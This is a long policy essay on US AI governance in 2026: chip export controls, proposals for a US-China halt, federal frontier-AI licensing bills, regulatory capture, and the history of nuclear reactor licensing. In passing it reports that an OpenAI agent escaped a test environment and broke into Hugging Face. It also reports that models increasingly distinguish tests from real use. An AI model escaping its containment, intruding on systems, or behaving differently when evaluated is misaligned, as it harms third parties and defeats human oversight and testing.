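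The measured gap between Chinese and American models is fairly small. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. It had earlier put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about three months. In September 2026, Trump claimed a larger lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining why he would not share American technology, so he had a reason to stress its value.

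A seven-month lag doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. The controls account for all seven months if those developers would have caught up given unlimited chips, and for none if they would have been seven months behind anyway.

The lag could well be small even if chips matter a lot, because a follower can copy the leader's ideas, as Gan's model assumes, and because China never completely lost access to American chips. Its companies could buy Nvidia's modified chips, rent better ones abroad and obtain others illegally. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by Singh claims that several leading Chinese developers built their latest models with chips banned from export to China. If he is right, the small lag is evidence of poor enforcement, not of a reduced need for American chips.

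The United States has about five times as much high-end compute as China. If compute quadruples each year in both countries, as it roughly did at OpenAI, China will reach today's American level in about fourteen months. The lag measured by Epoch AI is half that. Chinese developers may be making up the difference with copied ideas, better methods or rented chips, though this rough calculation ignores differences in how companies in the two countries use their compute.

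### Domestic chips and efficient methods

The main argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips, which would end American leverage. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals but have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Purser shares this worry but accepts in Asterisk that export controls help the United States keep its lead in the short run.

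China's government had already set a goal in 2014 of leading the world in semiconductors by 2030, and American companies helped by selling chipmaking equipment to China. These sales rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The figures exclude sales through other countries, but they suggest that free trade was also helping China build an independent chip industry. The controls may therefore have strengthened China's motive to build one while making the task harder.

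The results are mixed. In May 2025, the bureau concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls, which suggests that China's best-known alternative to Nvidia still depended on foreign technology. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his government's policy, but his account supports both sides, since Chinese chips are still worse but China seems willing to accept them to reduce its dependence. Frequent changes in American policy probably add to this willingness, because a company that expects to lose access again has less reason to build its systems around Nvidia.

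Controls may also encourage developers to find methods that need less compute. Sastry and colleagues accept this but note that every developer already has a strong incentive to look for them, because better methods make any stock of chips more productive. When Chinese developers publish such methods, American companies can use them on far more hardware. More efficient methods therefore help China reach a given capability level sooner, but don't necessarily close its gap with the frontier.

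### Proposals for a joint halt

An international halt would avoid displacement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, published a draft agreement for such a halt in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify their use. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

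American policy in the autumn of 2026 supports this. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

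None of this limits training. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. But the work Triolo describes could be useful later, because a joint halt would also need technical staff, reports from companies and agreed thresholds.

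### Monitoring and the power of the enforcer

Opponents of a worldwide halt object that it would require intrusive monitoring and a very powerful enforcer. Sastry and colleagues warn that records of who uses compute could expose private information and trade secrets, that remote "kill switches" in chips could be hacked, and that companies or governments could use central control for their own ends. American officials already have wide discretion under export law, which they used in June 2026 to take offline two models belonging to Anthropic, an American company.

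Proponents reply that inspectors would need to monitor only a very small share of chips. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and give companies protections such as judicial review. They also hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation had followed the rules, perhaps through a single yes-or-no result, without learning anything else about it. This technology needs more research before governments can rely on it.

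Enforcement may not require a single body with power over everyone. Under a proposal for multiparty control, several parties would have to agree before a risky training run could go ahead. Nuclear inspectors offer a precedent, since they track uranium with serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits without a world government. Chips may be easier to trace at the source, because a single company controls some steps in making them, while at least six manufacturers make each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. But because AI chips have many uses and enriched uranium has only a few, an inspector who found a cluster of chips would still have to find out what its owner was doing with it.

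Better algorithms are a bigger problem for this reply, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. If efficiency kept improving by a factor of 3.5 each year, the central estimate of Whitfill and colleagues, a training run that initially took 10,000 chips would take about 19 five years later. Inspectors would have to monitor universities and small businesses as well as a few hundred large data centres. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a halt, because algorithmic progress depends partly on compute.

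MIRI's ban on dangerous research is meant to prevent this decline in the number of chips needed. But inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would have to monitor researchers to enforce the ban, and the law rightly protects researchers' privacy and freedom of association. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a halt of a few years, when only large clusters could train a frontier model, but it becomes much stronger the longer the halt lasts.

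## Proposals for a federal agency that licenses frontier AI

Since 2023, politicians and AI companies have proposed several versions of an agency that would license AI models. Such an agency would have to decide which models are too dangerous to train, use or release, whereas officials can enforce chip controls by counting hardware and checking who owns it. The proposals differ in how much officials would need to know, and in whether development would continue while they gathered that information.

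### From Altman's testimony to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. According to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, an article hostile to the idea, Altman agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "a great analogy" for the regulation he wanted. Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the industry, preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. Christina Montgomery of IBM was more cautious, pointing out that companies are already liable if, for example, an algorithm discriminates in hiring.

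The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, feared that a few large companies would control AI. Altman replied that only a few could afford to train the largest models anyway, which would make the agency's work easier. Marcus warned that those companies could afford to comply with complicated rules, while startups could not.

In September 2025, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a Department of Energy programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. The department would draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill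 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

Biometric Update says companies would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, while Reason says they would need approval. Taking part would give officials information, but they could block a release only if the company also needed their approval.

### Three designs from 2026

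Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most restrictive proposal on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

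The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would license private assessors instead of AI models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the Under Secretary about serious incidents.
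- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor each year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed assessor, who reports to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify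 the order. The company could then go to court.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, a judge would decide whether to halt a model. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington for a halt, but no other federal body could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would apparently rule out orders like the one that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. The model's risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets the same level of harm but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

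| Design | Who decides | Main evidence | Stage | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Government tests | Before release | Fines of $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying |
| Sanders-Casar | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department's monitoring and model reviews | Development and release | Pause until rules exist, then refusal of approval |
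| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Reports by licensed private assessors | Development, release or internal use | Suspension for 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Reports by registered private evaluators | Release or use | Court order |

The designs also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, advanced development would stop until the new department was ready. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, it would continue until somebody found an imminent danger. Critics argue that an agency would not stop development because officials could not judge the technology. That follows for the FRONTIER Act, but incompetent officials could prolong the Sanders-Casar pause.

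A FRONTIER suspension would affect one developer, and the two orders could together last 135 days. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that developer would lose about one doubling while its rivals carried on. Requiring approval before release, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, would delay every developer's products. A six-month review would leave the public with models about one and a half doublings behind the developers' best. Developers could still train new models and use them internally unless the rules also covered those stages.

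### Where the proposals stand

None of these designs has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package. But by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, while the July text would block new state requirements on the same subjects.

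The Los Angeles Times said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Trump could still veto it after Democrats take control in January. Anthropic's proposal is still an early, private draft, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Lawmakers have several milder options. In *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a Senate bill on testing before deployment and a House bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. They also cite a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published another proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,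 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

### Four arguments against licensing

Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* deals mainly with the danger of restricting access to general-purpose models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

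1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, because its effects depend on what people do with it.
2. A regulator that demanded a guarantee would have to keep the full model away from the public.
3. The licensed companies and the government would still have full access, which would give them power over everyone else.
4. This imbalance of power is more dangerous than misuse by individuals.
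5. Governments should therefore regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development.

The second step applies to a strict licensing system but not to all the 2026 designs. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. If publishing a model's weights calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the Act counts it as a "substantial modification" and the developer must publish a new report. An open-source developer would have more paperwork but would not need permission. Howard's fear fits the Sanders-Casar bill much better, because one department would decide which advanced models the public could use.

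The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that licensing can keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They set out their objections in the 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* and developed them in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025):

1. Training a model of a given capability gets cheaper over time, so more and more people can do it.
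2. Licensing prevents misuse only if nearly all of them obey, including those abroad.
3. Enforcement would therefore require ever wider surveillance and would eventually fail.
4. In the meantime, society would depend on a few licensed models, and a flaw in one could affect everything built on it.
5. Governments should therefore strengthen society's defences against attacks instead of limiting who can build AI.

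In the 2025 essay, they add that a model often lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones. The same persuasive email could be used to sell a product or steal passwords, so defences have to work where the email arrives. This is a good argument against relying only on tests of the model. But defences take time to build, and a licence that held back a dangerous capability for two years would give banks, hospitals and software companies that time to prepare. The argument is also weaker when nobody is misusing the model. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent used an unreleased model, which the FRONTIER Act's rules on internal use would have covered but a licence required only for release would not.

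Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, and Adam Thierer argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that prior approval costs too much:

1. Most uses of AI are harmless or beneficial, and developers improve their products quickly.
2. If developers must wait for permission, the public loses these benefits for the length of the wait.
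3. Courts and existing agencies can already punish companies whose products cause harm.
4. Governments should therefore act against harmful results instead of licensing development.

Montgomery's testimony supports the claim about existing law. Punishment after the fact works well for a biased hiring tool, because a court can order the company to pay compensation and change its product. But no company could repair the damage from a disaster that kills thousands of people, and some could not pay for it. Chilson and Thierer therefore make a strong case against licensing ordinary AI products but a weaker one against rules limited to catastrophic risk. Thierer's more recent complaint, that the Sanders moratorium would let China take the lead, is also about delay. Because the FRONTIER Act makes nobody wait, the complaint counts very little against it, though it would count heavily against a general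 pause.

In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins accepts that advanced AI may be dangerous but objects to the powers of the Sanders-Casar department:

1. The department would decide which advanced models may exist.
2. AI will increasingly shape how people learn, work and communicate.
3. Officials with this power could favour friendly companies or political causes, and a single mistake would affect the whole country.
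4. The power should therefore be divided, for example among the states.

Haskins also cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, but concedes that they do not prove an AI regulator would fail. His argument about power is stronger, because the sponsors' summary mentions an expert advisory board but no time limits on orders, no hearings and no appeals. The FRONTIER Act provides for all three. Dividing power among the states also has a problem, since a model trained in Texas is available in every other state within minutes. Haskins acknowledges that supporters of a national regulator have a fair complaint about 50 different sets of rules.

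### How much officials would need to know

Officials lack the expertise for some of the tasks involved in regulating AI, but not all of them. To halt a named project, an official needs to know who runs it, where the computers are and what the law allows. A judge could order a company to switch off a model without knowing how it works. Checking that the company obeyed would take more skill, because a model can run on many machines, but investigators could use company records, inspections and employees' testimony.

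Anyone with a developer's records can check whether it used more than 10²⁶ operations, but choosing that threshold and revising it as methods improve takes more knowledge. If efficiency rises 3.5 times a year, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations with about 8 × 10²⁴ in two years and 2 × 10²³ in five. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider better algorithms, yet these are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

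Financial thresholds are easy to apply but can miss companies that build dangerous models. A developer enters each of the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers only if both its revenue and its spending are high enough. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing could spend $10 billion on a dangerous model without having to hire an assessor or publish a safety plan. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* would cover developers of very large models if they exceed either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year, according to Baker Botts. The laboratory would be covered under that rule because of its spending.

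*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in a way that is much harder to apply than a compute threshold. The definition includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already match people on many tasks, so a strict official might ban products already on sale, while a lenient one might wait for a model that could do everything a person can. The Los Angeles Times reports a narrower definition, in which the system must exceed human ability.

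The most difficult task is judging whether a model is safe. An evaluator has to find out what the model can do, guess how people will use it, and estimate how well the developer's precautions will work. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by also requiring assessors to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, its expected cost would be $100 million a year. An assessor who simply compared averages would approve the model if it was worth more than that to its users. Assessors could give extra weight to disasters, but the bill does not specify how much.

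The Sanders-Casar pause would need only a workable threshold, so a government could impose it fairly quickly. To end it properly, the department would have to learn to judge safety. If it could not, it would have to choose between a very long pause and approvals based on guesswork. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Department of Energy to make the same safety judgments.

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of this work to private assessors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that this uses the industry's specialists and greater capacity, while the Commerce Department sets the standards. But the Under Secretary could license an assessor only after finding every part of its methods adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The Secretary would also have to decide whether an assessor's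 warning justified a suspension. The government would need fewer experts than under the Sanders-Casar bill, but they would have to be good enough to tell a sound assessment from a poor one. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision on suspension to a judge, who could hear experts from both sides but might struggle to do so quickly in an emergency.

### Drug approval as a model

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to test the drug on people in a series of trials and show the FDA that it is safe and effective. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude that copying this procedure unchanged would suit frontier AI badly for several reasons.

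An AI model is hard to define as a regulated product because it can change after approval. A pill's chemical composition stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and a customer can adapt it further. Several companies may then share responsibility for the result. Regulators also can't assign reliable probabilities to the possible harms, whereas a drug trial can measure how often patients suffer a particular side effect. Finally, a model that attacks computers can harm people who have never used it, while a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it.

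A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A drug cannot do this, so a well-run drug trial provides stronger evidence than a similar test of a model would.

Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval regulation in the future. They think governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation, and that better tests could solve some of these problems. Governments might sensibly begin with incident reports and independent assessments, then require approval for dangers that evaluators can measure well. For example, a regulator might require approval based on tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons, long before anyone could certify the model as safe in general.

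The AI Now Institute is more optimistic about expertise. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), it argues that the FDA's power to demand evidence helped create the expertise the agency now relies on. Companies could not sell a drug without good trials, so they had to pay for research, and a profession developed to design and judge it. On this view, governments should not wait for the experts to exist before creating a regulator.

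This is a strong reply to the claim that officials will always be ignorant, but drug regulators could rely on an existing method. Researchers already knew how to run controlled trials in 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked, and the law spread their use. AI evaluators lack a comparable method for showing that a model is safe. A legal requirement would bring money and talent to the problem, but it can't guarantee that anyone will solve it, or by when.

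Opponents object that licensing would delay new models. Reason's article on the 2023 hearing notes that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient, and claims that slow approvals cause more deaths than fast ones would. Most of that time is spent on research and trials rather than the drug regulator's review, though many of the trials happen only because the regulator requires them. Even a small fraction of that wait would matter in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

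### Private assessors

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues compare disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warn that lawyers may propose technically impossible rules, while computer scientists may propose illegal or unworkable solutions. A licensing agency would need agreed standards for what counts as a safe model, and could protect established companies from competition. Auditors would also need standards, as well as access to the models and independence from the companies they examine.

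The FRONTIER Act addresses assessors' access quite well. A developer would have to give its assessor unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, and the assessor would have to report any serious limits on what it could see. On standards, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for frameworks and assessors, which is very little time to settle questions that researchers have not answered.

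The assessors' independence is the weakest part of the design, because each developer would choose its own assessor. An assessor that relied on one large client for its income would have a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the fee did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* also criticises Anthropic's draft for letting developers pay their evaluators. To limit this conflict, the FRONTIER Act would require assessors to disclose their funding, and an assessor could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate protections. Congress's auditors would also report each year on the assessors' independence. The government could reduce the conflict further by assigning assessors and paying them from a fee on the industry.

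### Regulatory capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes for its products or fix prices. A company that gains millions from a rule has a strong reason to lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. He noted, for example, that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since 1938.

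The AI industry meets some of the conditions that Stigler described. A few companies have a lot to gain from favourable rules, and they know more about the technology than anyone in government. Many critics were therefore suspicious when Altman asked for a licensing agency. But Stigler's theory also applies when an industry prevents regulation, since a company can profit from weak rules as well as from rules that exclude its rivals.

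Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss replied to the broader use of this theory in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They complain that writers often allege capture merely because an industry likes a rule or has lobbied for it. A convincing case should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and brought about the change. They distinguish weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation and is better answered by reform, from strong capture, where abolishing the agency makes sense because the public is worse off than it would be with no regulation.

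Anthropic's conduct shows how hard this test is to meet. The company has tried to influence the law by drafting a bill and presenting it to lawmakers. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic also delayed a Senate bill. Whether the company has moved policy away from the public interest is less clear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls its draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act but also "pretty reasonable", and more than other frontier developers have done. Congress has not passed either proposal, so the evidence so far shows that Anthropic has influence but does not establish capture.

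Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 lobbying and other advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. These interviews cannot measure how often regulatory capture happens, but they suggest that critics who worry only about licences protecting large firms may be missing a more common danger.

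The FRONTIER Act's direct costs would do little to protect large firms from new competitors, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. A startup could grow for years before it needed an assessor. The Sanders-Casar pause would hurt newcomers more if, as the summary implies, it stopped new advanced development but left existing products on sale. The leading companies could keep earning money from their current models, while a newcomer not yet at the frontier would have nothing comparable to sell.

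## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American reactor building

In June 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an AI agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked new nuclear power. When Altman praised the NRC in 2023, the magazine Reason complained that the commission had "basically regulated the nuclear power industry to near death".

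This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI agency would fail to stop anything. If the commission blocked reactors for decades, the danger is that an AI agency would have too much effect. But reactor orders were already collapsing when the commission opened, so regulation may explain only part of the decline.

### How the commission licensed reactors

Congress created the commission in 1974, 20 years after the law that launched the civilian industry, according to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. In January 1975 it took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

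A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it, so it could spend years on construction without knowing whether the commission would let it switch the reactor on. The commission later introduced a combined licence that covers both steps, according to the NRC's historical timeline.

The requirements also kept changing. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) reports that the energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Many of the new rules followed discoveries of hazards. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room full of cables. Even the free-market Cato Institute accepts that such experience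 justifies some of the standards.

Builders responded by strengthening structures, adding instruments and separating backup equipment so that one fire could not destroy all of it. An industry group estimated that during the 1970s these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so workers had to remove or alter finished work. Even small changes took a long time. Crews at Diablo Canyon in California found one part blocking another thousands of times. Each time, they had to document the conflict and work elsewhere for days or weeks until an engineer approved a new drawing.

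Former commissioner Peter Bradford testified in *U.S. Senate Hearing on "Three Mile Island"* (2009) that licensing hearings did not delay plants before the 1979 accident, because they took place before or during construction. He added that the commission had by then issued more licences than the next five countries combined. If he is right, the delays came mostly from changing requirements and problems on site rather than from waiting for permission.

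### Interest on unfinished reactors

Building the plant accounts for 60% to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, by the Institute for Progress's figures, whereas fuel can be 70% of the cost of electricity from natural gas. A utility has to borrow most of the money years before the reactor earns anything. Suppose it spreads its spending evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*. By the time the reactor opens, it will have cost

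*C* × (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*),

where *C* is the overnight cost, meaning the cost if the utility could build the reactor instantly and pay no interest.

American reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types often took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026). By the formula, stretching construction from five years to twelve raises the total cost by about 21% at 5% interest and 49% at 10%, before any spending on rework. Slow construction and high interest rates each increased the cost added by the other, so the resulting cost cannot be cleanly divided between them.

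### Reactors ordered, cancelled and completed

The table adds up yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. A full-power licence is the closest measure of a completed reactor.

| Period | Ordered | Cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 59 | 41 |
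| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 2 | 51 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 177 | 132 |

The commission did not block the reactors that utilities had ordered before it was created. It issued 68 full-power licences between 1975 and 1996, at least 55 of them for such reactors. The number of operable reactors rose from 55 at the end of 1974 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

New projects almost disappeared. Since 2003, utilities have completed only three reactors. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, a project dating from the 1970s, began commercial operation in 2016, according to *Nuclear power in the United States*. Vogtle 3 in Georgia followed in July 2023 and Vogtle 4 in 2024. In 2012, the commission approved two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, but the owners abandoned them in 2017 after their supplier, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy.

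### Falling demand and Three Mile Island

Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to four in 1975, the commission's first year. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They expected to sell less electricity than planned, and inflation made it harder to raise money. They delayed nuclear plants in particular because these cost so much and took so long to build.

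Congress's auditors reached a similar view. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) gives five main causes: slower growth in demand since 1974, difficulty raising money, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and problems with materials, skills and productivity on site. The auditors studied power plants in general, so nuclear safety rules can't account for all the cancellations and delays they found.

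The table's totals also imply that 82 of the 124 cancelled reactors never had a construction permit. Rules that forced builders to redo finished work could not have ended those projects directly, though a utility might well have cancelled its order after seeing how the rules affected another utility's half-built plant.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Orders for new reactors had nearly stopped by then, and 53 of the 124 cancellations had already happened, although many people date the end of American reactor building from the accident. The accident did a lot of damage to projects under way, because the new safety requirements were much more expensive to fit into a partly built plant than into a new one. They added only an estimated 10% to the labour cost and 15% to the material cost of a new plant. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology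 Assessment (OTA) described nuclear power as an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider".

No reactor construction started in the United States between 1977 and 2013. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body with reason to blame regulators, attributes this largely to cheaper power from natural gas and to the delays of the 1970s and 1980s. Falling demand better explains why orders stopped when they did. Regulation matters more in explaining why they didn't resume, because it helped make reactors slow and expensive to build.

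### How much of the cost came from safety rules

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus assembled the broadest set of cost data, covering the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The institute supports nuclear power, and Lovering and Nordhaus worked there. American costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after Three Mile Island (in 2010 dollars). The median reactor under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much as those completed before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

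The later plants had to meet the rules of the mid-1970s and suffered from falling productivity, so Pielke oversimplifies in attributing the 2.8-fold difference to regulatory changes after the accident. Lovering and her colleagues don't assign a share of the rise to safety rules. Their data also show that other factors mattered a lot, since St. Lucie 2 in Florida took just six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, while other plants under the same regulator cost three times as much.

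Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) make the sharpest criticism in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the real price of a slow project. They also argue that the French figures omit €33 billion of €106 billion in costs, and that the South Korean figures come from the state utility without an independent audit. South Korea is the only country in the data where costs clearly fell in the modern era. These faults seriously weaken the case that nuclear power needn't become more expensive. But including interest would make the American cost increase larger, and would add to the cost of any delay that regulators caused.

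In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied the costs of 107 American reactors. They found that the overnight cost slightly more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Costs rose even among reactors of the same standard design, where practice should have made building cheaper.

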